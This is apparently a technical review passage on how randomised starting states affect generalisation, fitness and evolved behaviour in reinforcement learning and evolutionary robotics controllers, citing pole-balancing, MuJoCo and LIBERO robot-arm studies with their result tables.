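Training on 100 seeds instead of one improved the score by about 51 points, both with test starts of the original width and with starts 100 times as wide. Widening the test starts a hundredfold lowered the score by about 9 points, whether the controller had trained on one seed or 100. Training on more seeds therefore made the controllers better at throwing but no less sensitive to wider starts. Varied training helped, but much of the improvement could come from practice with different goals.

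Making the Thrower's starting range 20 times wider had little effect on its performance, whereas Walker2D's performance collapsed at a κ of 0.3. The Thrower's standard range may be so narrow that the arm still starts close to its usual posture even when the range is 20 times wider. A walker can also fall at the beginning of an episode, while an arm fixed to a base has time to correct its position before throwing.

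### Simple controllers are brittle too

A large neural network has enough adjustable weights to memorise a great deal, so one might expect a simpler controller to generalise better. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained two simple kinds of controller on six standard movement tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. Linear controllers calculated each motor command as a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. RBF controllers first passed random combinations of the readings through sine functions, then took a weighted sum of the results.

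Linear and RBF controllers both learned the standard tasks well. On the Walker task, the average return was 5,234 with a linear controller and 5,867 with an RBF controller, compared with a published result of 5,594 for a neural network. RBF controllers scored higher than the published neural network results on five of the six tasks.

These controllers were also brittle. Rajeswaran and colleagues call them "trajectory-centric" because they work only near the states they usually visit in training. The Walker moved well when it began upright and close to its normal gait, but a small push made it fall and it couldn't get up. The Swimmer couldn't turn back after a change of heading. Narrow training therefore made these controllers brittle even though they had few weights, which fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that training from too few starts can leave even a linear controller underdetermined.

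Rajeswaran and colleagues then trained from a wider range of starting conditions. Some episodes began with the Walker lying on the ground, so it had to learn to get up as well as walk, and the Swimmer and Ant began facing random directions. But they also added rewards for returning to the desired height or heading, removed the rules that ended an episode after a fall, and changed physical properties such as mass and motor strength. Differences between the original and modified tasks therefore can't be attributed to the starting conditions alone.

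Their disturbance test comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting conditions. It included controllers trained from narrow starts and controllers trained from diverse starts, and a fall did not end an episode for either group. The test pushed the Walker and Hopper for half a second and changed the Swimmer's heading by up to 90 degrees. None of the controllers had experienced these disturbances in training, and every test episode began from the same position and velocity. The controllers trained from diverse starts travelled farthest.

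This is evidence that randomising starts helps a controller cope with disturbances during an episode. It doesn't measure how much randomising helps across a wide range of starts, although a push does put the body in an unfamiliar state from which it has to recover. Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that a more diverse start distribution was enough to produce robust controllers in these tasks, which is a strong claim given the other changes they made.

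In results averaged over three runs of the modified Walker task, an RBF controller with 500 sine features did best and a neural network came second. A linear controller learned to get up and move forward but walked less efficiently. Simple controllers could therefore learn to recover when trained from diverse starts.

### Equal training scores, unequal test scores

More recent work has shown how much the learning algorithm can affect a controller's performance from new starts. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) trained agents in BabyAI and MiniGrid, two sets of grid-world tasks. The agent moves between rooms to reach a goal, and in some tasks it must unlock doors, pick up objects or follow a series of written instructions.

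The agents first learned to copy expert demonstrations. Hamid and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve the agents on 50 fixed configurations per task, each with a set layout and mission. They compared REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with PPO, which limits how far each update can change the controller. They also tested their own method, Poly-PPO, which modifies PPO to reward groups of attempts that are successful and different from each other.

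For the test, they kept the same layouts and missions but changed where the agent started. They ran the original imitation-trained agent 100 times to find which rooms it could reach, then picked ten random starting positions in each. Unlike the short random delays used to vary the start of Atari games, the new starts often put the agent in a different room, where it needed a different route. The table gives the percentage success rate from the usual starts, then from the new ones.

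| Task | Before reinforcement learning | REINFORCE | PPO | Poly-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 → 30.2 | 73.0 → 41.3 | 46.2 → 21.1 | 80.2 → 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 → 15.2 | 39.8 → 22.0 | 33.4 → 12.5 | 63.2 → 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 → 20.0 | 45.4 → 19.3 | 32.2 → 16.6 | 47.0 → 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 → 23.8 | 33.4 → 22.5 | 38.8 → 26.6 | 45.2 → 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 → 65.0 | 89.6 → 82.7 | 89.2 → 15.3 | 92.4 → 88.7 |

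Only the start changed between the two scores, and every method that used reinforcement learning had a gap between them on every task. The most striking case is Four Rooms, where REINFORCE and PPO had almost identical success rates from the usual starts, but from the new ones REINFORCE succeeded in 82.7 per cent of attempts and PPO in only 15.3 per cent.

The imitation-trained agent lost only about 5 points in Four Rooms, so harder starts are unlikely to explain PPO's 74-point loss. In four of the five tasks, PPO also did worse from the new starts than the agent it was meant to improve. Further training from familiar starts can therefore damage abilities a controller already has, as well as failing to add new ones.

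Poly-PPO did best from the new starts on every task in the table. Its training included restarts from states part-way through earlier attempts, so it practised from more starting points. But the training also rewarded varied behaviour, and Hamid and colleagues did not separate the two effects in this test. The experiment therefore measures the gap well but can't show how much of Poly-PPO's advantage came from the more varied starts.

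### Robot arms trained largely by imitation

Large neural networks for robot arms have a similar problem with starting positions. Most tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. The controllers are mainly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learned largely by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, so their failures are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

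In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues tested ten models after changing one aspect of a task at a time. To vary the robot's start, they randomly shifted the arm's joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the objects, instruction and physics the same.

Every model lost at least 44 percentage points. UniVLA did best under this change, falling from 95.2 to 50.3 per cent, while π₀ fell from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent. One model, RIPT-VLA, was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. It fell from 97.5 to 36.7 per cent, almost the same as the drop from 97.1 to 37.2 per cent for the imitation-trained OpenVLA-OFT. In this case, the added reinforcement learning did not make the model noticeably more robust.

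Changes to the objects also lowered success, but the published table combines moving the target object with adding distracting objects, which changes more than the starting position. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, several models still performed well with distractors but did much worse when the target moved. They suggest that the models had learned where the objects usually were instead of how to find them.

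They also collected more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in more varied scenes and used them to train one model further. Its success rate rose from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with changed arm positions, and from 68.7 to 77.6 per cent with changed object layouts. The more varied training helped, but the new data changed many things at once and also added extra training. Success rose much more with changed camera positions (37 points) than with changed arm positions (8.6 points).

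*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) is another set of tests built on the same tasks. It attributes scores above 90 per cent on the original benchmark largely to rote memorisation. It changes objects, positions, the wording of instructions and the task itself, so only the position tests are directly relevant to starting states. The protocol described in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses 200 episodes for each combination of task group and change. At a success rate of 50 per cent, this gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop but too large to rank models that score within a few points of each other.

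Newer models differ greatly in how well they handle changed arm positions. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a version of the ABot-M0 model succeeded in 96.75 per cent of standard LIBERO episodes but, without further training, in only 60.77 per cent of those with new arm positions. The model tested in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2 per cent of standard episodes and 96.2 per cent of those with new arm positions. Its training gave extra weight to errors that the robot's actions could affect.

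The second result also shows that the task can be impossible from at most about 4 per cent of the changed arm positions in LIBERO-Plus, so the earlier models' low scores came almost entirely from the models. ΔWAM was trained on the official demonstrations, without the varied ones that Fei and colleagues had added. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes this as the benchmark's official procedure, in which models are trained on the standard data and tested on the changed versions without adaptation. Scores obtained this way measure the gap, and ΔWAM's score shows that a good training method can make it small even without randomised starts.

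The controller in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) had a limited ability to adapt its movements to object positions outside its training data. According to the paper, larger and more diverse robot datasets should reduce the problem.

### One demonstration followed by practice

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They began with π₀.₅, a large model trained on many robot tasks, which failed every attempt at ten long LIBERO tasks. After learning to imitate one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 33.5 per cent of attempts on average. They then froze it and used trial and error to train a small network to correct its proposed movements, which raised the average success rate to 91.2 per cent.

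These scores came from the usual object positions. On three of the tasks, Kowshik and colleagues also moved the target objects by up to 5, 10 or 20 cm and turned them slightly, without changing the task or physics. They checked that each object remained visible, upright and clear of other objects.

The table gives success rates in per cent. It also includes controllers that imitated 50 human demonstrations without reinforcement learning, and controllers that were trained further on a gradually wider range of object positions.

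| Task | Training | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm | Up to 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket | One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket | The same, then wider positions | 68.7 | 28.7 | – |
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket | Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 94.7 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| Bowl in drawer | One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 88.7 | 70.0 | 37.3 |
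| Bowl in drawer | Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 59.3 | 45.3 | 23.3 |
| Two coffee pots on stove | One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| Two coffee pots on stove | The same, then wider positions | 70.0 | 75.3 | – |
| Two coffee pots on stove | Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 84.0 | 76.0 | 25.3 |

With the soup and sauce in their usual places, the controller trained on one demonstration and reinforcement learning succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time. Its success rate was 30 points lower with shifts of up to 5 cm and 69 points lower with shifts of up to 10 cm. The controller trained on 50 demonstrations did much better in both tests, but the difference can't be attributed to randomisation alone, because the two controllers also differed in the number of demonstrations and in whether they were trained with reinforcement learning.

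On the bowl task, the controller that started from one demonstration and then practised did better at every distance than the one trained on 50 demonstrations. On the other two tasks, more demonstrations worked better than practice.

To test one explanation for why 50 human demonstrations helped, Kowshik and colleagues trained the large model to imitate 50 successful episodes from a controller trained with reinforcement learning. The resulting controller still did much worse with moved objects than the one trained on human demonstrations, so the number of examples and the type of network can't explain the difference. The human demonstrations covered a wider range of states, which supports the idea that coverage matters, although people may also have moved the arm in more useful ways.

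Controllers trained with reinforcement learning could still fail completely when positions changed more. In five tasks, Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects, a change taken from *LIBERO-PRO*. The controllers' average success rate was 88.7 per cent before the swap and zero after it. A swap changes only the start, but the arm may have to approach from another direction or handle the objects in a different order. The researchers did not report how the controllers trained on 50 demonstrations handled swaps, so this test can't show whether broader training would prevent the failures.

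The strongest evidence in these experiments that randomisation helps comes from extra training with a wider range of object positions. Kowshik and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on the soup and coffee-pot tasks without adding demonstrations, shifting objects by up to 5 cm, then 10 and finally 20. For shifts of up to 10 cm, average success on the two tasks rose from 18.3 to 52.0 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for the controllers trained on 50 demonstrations. Nearly all of the remaining difference came from the soup task.

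Here the researchers changed the starting positions but not the learning method. However, the controllers trained from a wider range of starting positions also had more training than those they were compared with. Another group given the same extra training from the usual positions would show how much of the improvement came from the wider range.

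## How randomised starts change fitness and the behaviours that evolve

Randomised starts train a controller on a wider range of situations, but they also change the score that the algorithm maximises. The controller that scores highest from fixed starts may score lower than another when the score is an average over many starts, and that other controller may behave quite differently.

### A specialist against a generalist

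Suppose a specialist scores 1.0 from the usual start and 0.2 from anywhere else, while a generalist scores 0.85 from every start (the numbers are invented). If a share w of episodes begin from the usual start, the specialist's average is

1.0 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w.

The specialist's average exceeds 0.85 only when w is above 0.65 / 0.8, or about 81 per cent. In fixed-start training, w is 1, so the specialist wins. If each candidate runs for eight episodes, the specialist averages 0.90 and wins when seven begin from the usual start, but averages 0.80 and loses when six do.

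The break-even point depends on the specialist's score from other starts. If it scored 0.6 from them instead of 0.2, it would win whenever the usual start made up more than 62.5 per cent of episodes. Real controllers also get worse gradually as the start moves away from the familiar one. A narrow range of random starts may therefore contain only states that the specialist handles well, and randomising within that range then doesn't change which controller wins.

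Luck also affects which controller wins. If half of all episodes begin from the usual start, the specialist averages 0.6 and should lose to the generalist, which scores 0.85. But if the program tests each candidate on a single random episode, the specialist has a 50 per cent chance of getting the usual start and winning with a score of 1.0. With eight episodes, it wins only if at least seven begin from the usual start, which happens about 3.5 per cent of the time.

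### Three reasons for a lower training score

Training scores were lower with random starts in 8 of the 16 double-pole comparisons from 2018. This may be because the random starts were harder, because the controllers gave up some performance at the usual starts to do better elsewhere, or because noisier scores led the algorithm to keep worse candidates.

Testing the random-start controller on the usual starts shows how much of the fall comes from harder starts. In the invented two-by-two table used earlier, the total fall from 1.00 to 0.68 consists of 0.28 from harder starts and 0.04 from worse performance on the usual ones. The 0.68 has to be measured in a fresh test rather than taken from training.

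The loss of 0.04 could still come from a real trade-off or a poor search. To find out, an experimenter can repeat the training with the same range of starts and number of generations, but more episodes per candidate. If the loss shrinks, noisy scores probably caused part of it. If it persists even after longer training, a trade-off becomes more likely, especially for a controller that has to estimate the velocities.

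It is also possible to measure the noise directly. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, scored every candidate in a population twice, with independent random variations, and compared the two rankings. Despite the title, they didn't change the robots' bodies. By "morphological variation" they mean differences in starting posture and random errors in the motors' actions. Their measure is

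IV = the average of |r₁ − r₂| / (s − 1),

where r₁ and r₂ are a candidate's two ranks and s is the size of the population. IV is 0 if the rankings are identical and about 0.333 if they are pure chance. They then define a signal-to-noise ratio as (0.333 − IV) / 0.333.

With the simulator's standard variation in starting posture, this ratio was 25 per cent for a one-legged hopper and only 3 per cent for a humanoid. In the hopper's population of 40, 25 per cent means that candidates moved about ten places on average between the two rankings, compared with 13 if the rankings had been random. The hopper still learned to move well, so a noisy ranking isn't necessarily a problem. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest narrowing the range or adding episodes when IV is high and evolution is also failing to progress.

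### Scores from the usual starts

*Learning and evolution* gives the most direct evidence on whether training from random starts worsens performance from the usual ones. In it, Paolo Pagliuca tested random-start controllers on the eight fixed double-pole starts. With each method's best settings, they scored 0.05 to 0.28 lower than controllers trained from the fixed starts, but the fixed-start runs used larger populations.

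The appendix allows a fairer comparison for SSS because the population and mutation rate are the same under both conditions. All the scores in this table come from the eight fixed starts, and each is an average over 30 runs.

| Mutation rate | Population | Trained on fixed starts | Trained on random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.088 | 0.648 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.420 | 0.636 |
| 1% | 200 | 0.699 | 0.577 |
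| 5% | 10 | 0.762 | 0.862 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.989 | 0.903 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.996 | 0.834 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.992 | 0.825 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.993 | 0.812 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.990 | 0.775 |

With a mutation rate of 5 per cent and a population of 50, controllers trained from random starts scored 0.086 lower at the usual starts than those trained from fixed starts. Based on the spread between runs, the standard error of this difference is about 0.015, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss would not have been visible in the training scores, which were 0.991 with random starts and 0.989 with fixed ones.

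Lucky draws probably explain much of that 0.991. Across all 30 combinations of mutation rate and population size that the study lists, the random-start controllers scored lower on the fixed starts than they had in training. Some of this difference may arise because the fixed starts lie at the edges of the random range and are harder than average. But at mutation rates of 1 to 10 per cent, the difference was larger with 500 networks than with 10, as one would expect if more networks were competing for the luckiest draw. (At 20 per cent, where the scores were much lower, it was smaller.)

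The method that combines SSS with hill climbing gives an extreme example. During its hill-climbing phase, the program scores each network on its own eight random starts and keeps a mutated network if it scores higher than the current one. The program doesn't retest the current network, so it can keep a network with a lucky score for a long time. In the runs with the longest hill-climbing phase, the average training score was 0.932, but the same controllers scored only 0.233 on the fixed starts.

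Training on random starts doesn't always lower the score on fixed ones. In 8 of the 30 combinations, controllers trained on random starts outperformed controllers trained on the eight fixed starts, even on those fixed starts. All eight combinations had mutation rates of 5 per cent or less and populations of 100 or fewer. This is probably because the fixed-start search got stuck early, with too few new variants to escape, while changing the starts helped in the way that added noise can.

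This is evidence that varied starts can improve a poor search, but tuning the mutation rate improved performance on the eight fixed starts more. The best fixed-start setting reached 0.996 on those starts, and the best random-start setting reached 0.903. In reinforcement learning, the *Amidar* player that began its training episodes with 50 random actions also improved from the normal start, so varied training starts can improve performance from the usual start there too.

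### Varied bodies cost more

Triebold and Yaman (2023), in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, found much larger losses, but they varied the robots' bodies, not their starts. They used xNES to evolve controllers on between 1 and 64 versions of a body. In the Ant task, for example, the versions differed in upper and lower leg length. They used one version in each generation and also tested the best network on all versions.

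Specialists evolved on the standard Ant had a median score of 1,482 on that body, compared with 562 for generalists evolved on 64 bodies. In Walker2D, the scores were 2,420 and 843. (The published scores are negative because the program minimised them.) The generalists coped with far more bodies. In the Ant task, they handled 112 test bodies well enough, compared with 14 for the specialists.

In cart-pole balancing, the simplest task, varying the pole's length and mass did not lower the median score with the standard pole. The median controller still got the best possible score, although results differed more between runs. The share of test poles that the controllers could balance well enough rose from 37 to 69 per cent.

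In the harder tasks, one controller often wasn't enough. When progress stalled, the program set aside the bodies on which the current controller did worst and evolved another controller for them. For 64 bodies, it ended up with an average of 2.3 controllers for Ant and 3.1 for Walker2D.

The losses of more than 60 per cent in Ant and Walker2D don't reliably indicate how much random starts would reduce fitness. The controllers received no information about their leg lengths, so the same rule had to control bodies that needed different movements. Changing only the starts needn't create that conflict. Some of the loss may also reflect less practice on the standard body, because the specialists spent all their training on it. Triebold and Yaman acknowledge this possibility for another walking task.

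In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) gives a similar warning about randomising a simulator's physics. A controller trained across very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so move too cautiously even on the standard robot. Lee recommends testing both on the standard robot and under conditions left out of training. Controllers trained from randomised starts can be tested the same way, from the standard start and from starts left out of training.

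### Shaking the cart

Changing the starts can also change how a controller solves a task. In pole balancing without velocity readings, some controllers trained from a single start keep the poles up by shaking the cart rapidly from side to side. This gets a good score without estimating velocities.

Gruau and colleagues concluded that networks could balance a single pole without learning to compute velocities. For the double-pole task, they therefore introduced a fitness function that forces the network to compute them. According to Pagliuca and colleagues, this function adds to the score a "damping" term that is highest when the cart stays near the centre, the long pole stays upright and both move slowly. A controller that shakes the cart scores lower on this term, even if the poles stay up.

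Researchers have described two purposes for the term. In their abstract, Gruau and colleagues mention only the computation of velocities, while Pagliuca and colleagues report that some authors also credited the term with preventing brittle solutions based on rapid oscillation. The two purposes are closely related, since a controller that can compute the velocities can correct a fall without shaking the cart.

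Pagliuca and colleagues left out the damping term to avoid making the task easier. They report that rapid oscillation never occurred when controllers had to balance the poles from several different starts, whether those starts were fixed or random. Using varied starts therefore seems to have been enough, without drawing new ones for every evaluation.

A rough calculation suggests that, from the eight fixed starts, a controller that only shook the cart would have lost to one that could stop it. In two of these starts, the cart is at the centre and moving at 1.215 metres per second. If a controller's pushes to the left and right cancel out, the cart keeps drifting and reaches the end of the track, 2.4 m away, in about two seconds. An episode lasts 20 seconds, so the controller scores about 0.1 from each of the two starts. Even if it were perfect from the other six, its fitness would be only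 (6 + 0.2) / 8, or about 0.78, whereas several of the methods reached 1.0 across all eight.

Pagliuca and colleagues don't say how often oscillation occurred in their own single-start runs. Those runs also used smaller networks and much longer episodes, so the number of starts wasn't the only difference.

### Why evolution stops relying on what varies

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) gives a more general account of why variation removes certain strategies. It addresses the problem that controllers evolved in a simulator often failed on real robots. Evolving them on real robots avoided this but was very slow. One earlier experiment needed 65 hours to evolve a controller that could move a small wheeled robot around without collisions.

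Jakobi divides a simulation into two parts. The "base set" is the interactions between robot and world that the experimenter has chosen to model, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby object. The "implementation aspects" are everything else a controller could come to depend on, including arbitrary values the programmer had to fill in to make the simulation run. The implementation aspects have no counterpart in reality, so a controller that depends on them will probably fail on the real robot.

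The remedy is to change every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on a particular value then does well only when that value comes up. Like the specialist, it scores highly in too few trials to win on average. Jakobi also recommends varying the base set slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

A fixed start is an accidental feature of the simulation if the real robot will begin in different places. If a simulated robot always starts at the same end of a corridor, its controller can learn to drive for three seconds and turn left into an opening without using its sensors. If the starting point varies by several metres, the robot usually hits a wall when it makes the timed turn, and a controller that senses the opening scores higher on average.

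The argument applies only to controllers that do well reliably. If each candidate gets one or two trials, a controller that relies on an accidental feature can still be selected by luck. The variation also has to be large enough to make such a controller fail. If the corridor robot's start varied by only a centimetre, the timed turn would still work. Jakobi notes that strategies which constantly correct themselves usually tolerate inaccuracy best, but that a crude strategy can succeed when the task doesn't require precision.

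Jakobi tested the method with two deliberately crude simulations. In one, controllers evolved to make a small wheeled robot perform a simple memory task. In the other, they evolved to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. Controllers that were reliably fit in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots. The experiments tested transfer from simulation to reality, so they support the general principle more than any particular claim about start states.

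### Exploits that work from any start

Random starts can't remove a trick that works equally well from every start. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, evolved networks to drive a simulated wheeled robot around an arena without hitting anything. At each step, the network selected one of four actions: move forward, move backward, turn left or turn right. Fitness increased with speed and straight driving, and an episode ended at the first collision. Every evaluation used ten episodes from random positions.

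In half of the runs, the robot rapidly alternated between moving forward and backward at full speed. The simulator had no inertia, so the robot could reverse instantly, and it avoided every obstacle by staying in roughly the same place. This worked wherever the robot started, so averaging over ten random positions didn't penalise it. In Jakobi's terms, the missing inertia was an implementation aspect that stayed the same in every trial. Godzik and colleagues prevented this behaviour by rewarding only forward movement.

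Their second task shows that random placement can rule out only a narrow range of unwanted behaviours. The robot had to keep moving but return to a charging area, marked by a light and randomly placed in each episode, before its energy ran out. Most of the controllers that set the motor speeds directly stayed close to the charging area and wandered into it from time to time. Other controllers, which switched between ready-made behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and stopping, explored until their energy was low and then headed for the light.

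Godzik and colleagues then moved the controllers to an arena three times as large. The best of the groups that stayed close to the charging area lost only a few per cent of its fitness. The explorers lost between about 12 and more than 20 per cent, because they didn't turn back in time. When obstacles stood between the robot and the charging area, none of the controllers could reach it, although controllers evolved with obstacles did almost as well as those in the empty arena. During training, the position of the charging area had varied, but the size of the arena and the absence of obstacles had not.

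### Walking or standing still

More varied starts can favour a safe but unambitious strategy if the task allows one. Carvalho and Nolfi found this with five simulated robots, which they evolved with a method developed at OpenAI. The robots had to move towards a target as fast as possible. In one set of experiments, the fitness function rewarded mainly progress, and in another it added a bonus at every step for staying upright.

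With the bonus, most runs produced robots that quickly took up a stable posture and held it. A robot that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 points in most of the tasks, without risking a fall by walking. When the researchers reduced the spread of starting joint angles from 0.1 to 0.03 radians (about 6 degrees to 2), some of the Ant and HalfCheetah robots learned to walk. The humanoid didn't benefit in the same way and fell after a few steps.

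With the fitness function that mainly rewarded progress, four of the robots learned to move well even from the wider starts. The humanoid did not learn to walk from the wider starts, but it did in most runs with narrower ones. Its signal-to-noise ratio under the wider starts was 3 per cent, which suggests that selection had become almost random. The wider starts seem to have prevented the search from finding any good controller for the humanoid, rather than favouring a generalist over a specialist.

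Evaluating each candidate over more episodes doesn't always produce better behaviour, even though it should make the ranking more accurate. Carvalho and Nolfi tried between one and ten episodes per candidate, and increased the total training in proportion. More episodes improved the hopper, the Ant and the humanoid, made no significant difference to HalfCheetah, and made Walker2D worse. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that averaging over many episodes may favour "mediocre but reliable" strategies.

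Random motor errors had a different effect from random starts. In experiments with the upright bonus and the narrower starts, robots that evolved with large motor errors did better than those that evolved with small ones, even when tested with small errors. The large errors made evolution less likely to get stuck on standing still. They improved both robustness and performance under nearly normal conditions, which suggests that a controller doesn't always have to give up one for the other.

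Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that evolution tolerates variation in actions much better than variation in starting posture. Action errors build up gradually, and the robot can correct them as it moves, whereas an awkward posture can determine the outcome of the episode before the robot takes a step. Their gains in peak performance therefore come from noisy actions. The narrower range of starting postures gave better results.

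## Choosing how many starts to train on and how often to change them

Randomising the starts means choosing several settings, and poor choices can cancel the benefit. Much of the evidence comes from two pole-balancing studies by researchers in Rome. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) compared conditions that stayed the same for a whole run with conditions redrawn at various intervals. In *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019) made the same comparison with five algorithms, then tried their method on car racing and a robot swarm.

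The 2017 experiments varied the starts, the slope (from level to 15 degrees) and the friction between the cart and the surface from episode to episode. The results therefore apply to varied conditions in general. The controller had sensors for slope and friction but not for velocity. The 2019 pole-balancing experiments used the long-pole task and varied only the starts.

### The range

A controller trained on too narrow a range of starts scores well inside that range and much worse just outside it. If the range is too wide, almost every candidate fails immediately, so their ranking depends on luck and fitness stays near its initial level. This seems to have happened to the humanoid in Carvalho and Nolfi's experiments.

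Hopeless starts waste episodes and can also distort the ranking of candidates. Suppose 30 per cent of the range is hopeless and each candidate runs from its own 20 random starts. Each will draw six hopeless starts on average, but the number will typically be off by about two, which shifts the candidate's score by about 0.1 regardless of how good it is. If all the candidates run from the same 20 starts, the hopeless ones lower every score by the same amount.

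Bad starts can sometimes be removed in advance. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robot arms in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. They generated a large set of starts, checked them for collisions, and ran the simulator for a few steps to let each scene settle. This removes physically invalid states, but the task may still be impossible from some of the valid ones.

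Varying one quantity can also vary others. In the car-racing task, Pagliuca and Nolfi varied only where on the circuit the car started. A car that starts just before a bend enters it slowly, while one that starts further back enters it fast, so the random positions also trained the controllers at different speeds.

With few episodes, random draws can leave parts of the range unsampled. Latin hypercube sampling reduces this problem. For 20 episodes, it divides each variable's range into 20 equal slices and draws one starting value from each.

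### The number of episodes per controller

When the total number of episodes is fixed, testing each controller on more of them makes its fitness score more accurate but leaves fewer generations. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many episodes per controller. Milano and colleagues gave every run 50 million episodes and a population of 100. By their formula, a run lasts 20,000 generations with 25 episodes per controller, but only 2,500 with 200.

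They tested the evolved controllers on 1,000 new conditions. The table gives the best average score, out of 1,000, among the mutation rates and levels of added noise they tried. Each average comes from ten runs, and a dash marks a combination they didn't list.

| Episodes per controller | Conditions never redrawn | Redrawn every generation | Redrawn every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3 | 130.2 | – |
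| 15 | – | 681.8 | – |
| 25 | – | 709.5 | 760.2 |
| 50 | 646.4 | 698.9 | 745.2 |
| 100 | 658.1 | – | 718.9 |
| 150 | 653.9 | – | 716.4 |
| 200 | 658.7 | 617.2 | 678.6 |
| 300 | 625.5 | – | – |

With fixed starting conditions, training on 200 episodes gave the highest score, though 100 did almost as well. When the conditions were redrawn during training, 25 episodes worked best. A fixed set has to be large because the controller never trains on any other conditions. Redrawing brings in new conditions over the generations, so each controller needs fewer episodes.

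A single episode was far too few, even when its starting conditions changed every generation. Controllers with 200 episodes did worse when the conditions changed every generation than when they stayed fixed. Retesting the parents, which took half of the episodes in the 2018 SSS runs, may be part of the reason.

The 2019 study tried between 1 and 1,000 episodes, with new starts every generation. Two of its algorithms, CMA-ES and sNES, are like xNES in that they search by adjusting a probability distribution over a network's weights. The table gives the fraction of each test episode that the controllers survived, averaged over 40 runs.

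| Method | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.087 | 0.508 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.600 | 0.558 | 0.517 |
| CMA-ES | 0.125 | 0.413 | 0.455 | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.441 | 0.412 |
| sNES | 0.139 | 0.421 | 0.483 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.475 | 0.465 |
| SSS | 0.099 | 0.213 | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.088 |
| NEAT | 0.068 | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.064 |

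Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that about 50 episodes are enough for any of these methods. For SSS, however, 10 episodes gave a clearly higher score than 50. The three methods that adjust a distribution gave similar results with anything from 50 to 200 episodes, so tuning the number precisely gains little.

If each candidate is scored on too few episodes, the training score is far above the score on new starts, and the ranking changes when the same candidates are run again from other starts. With too many episodes, the two scores agree, but both are still rising when the training budget runs out.

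The number of starts can also vary between candidates. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, added "races" to CMA-ES for tasks with random starts. Every candidate runs a few episodes, from which the program calculates an interval that very probably contains the candidate's true average. A candidate stops running once its interval is clearly above or below those of enough others, and the rest run again. The race ends when the program has chosen the parents of the next generation or reached a limit on episodes. In sample runs, this limit stayed low early in training, when the candidates differed a lot, and later rose to the maximum of 50.

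On a task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, both versions of the race succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs with each of the nine settings tried. Ordinary CMA-ES with a fixed number of episodes did so with 18 of 32 settings. But the races did worse than ordinary CMA-ES on a simulated swimmer with three segments. They succeeded in more than half of the runs with five or six of nine settings, depending on the version, compared with 11 of 12 for ordinary CMA-ES. With four segments, the races failed altogether. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel suspect that the limit of 50 was too high, which made each generation use too many episodes.

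Strens and Moore (2002), in *Policy Search using Paired Comparisons*, also found that adapting the number of episodes to each comparison made learning faster.

### Giving every candidate the same starts

If each candidate is tested from a separate random set of starts, a weak one can win because its starts were easier. The two controllers in the earlier testing example succeed from 70 and 75 per cent of starts. Over 20 episodes with separate starts, the worse one gets the higher score about 30 per cent of the time. Using the same 20 starts for both reduces this to about 11 per cent without adding any episodes.

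Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore store the starts in a table, with one entry per episode, and use the same table for every candidate in a generation. The experimenter chooses how often the program replaces the table.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013), first published in 2000, instead keeps one sample for the whole search. It draws a set of "scenarios" before training. Each scenario is a start state and a list of random numbers, which the simulator uses for chance events such as gusts of wind. The same controller then gets exactly the same score every time, which makes small improvements visible and allows standard optimisation methods, including gradient-based ones.

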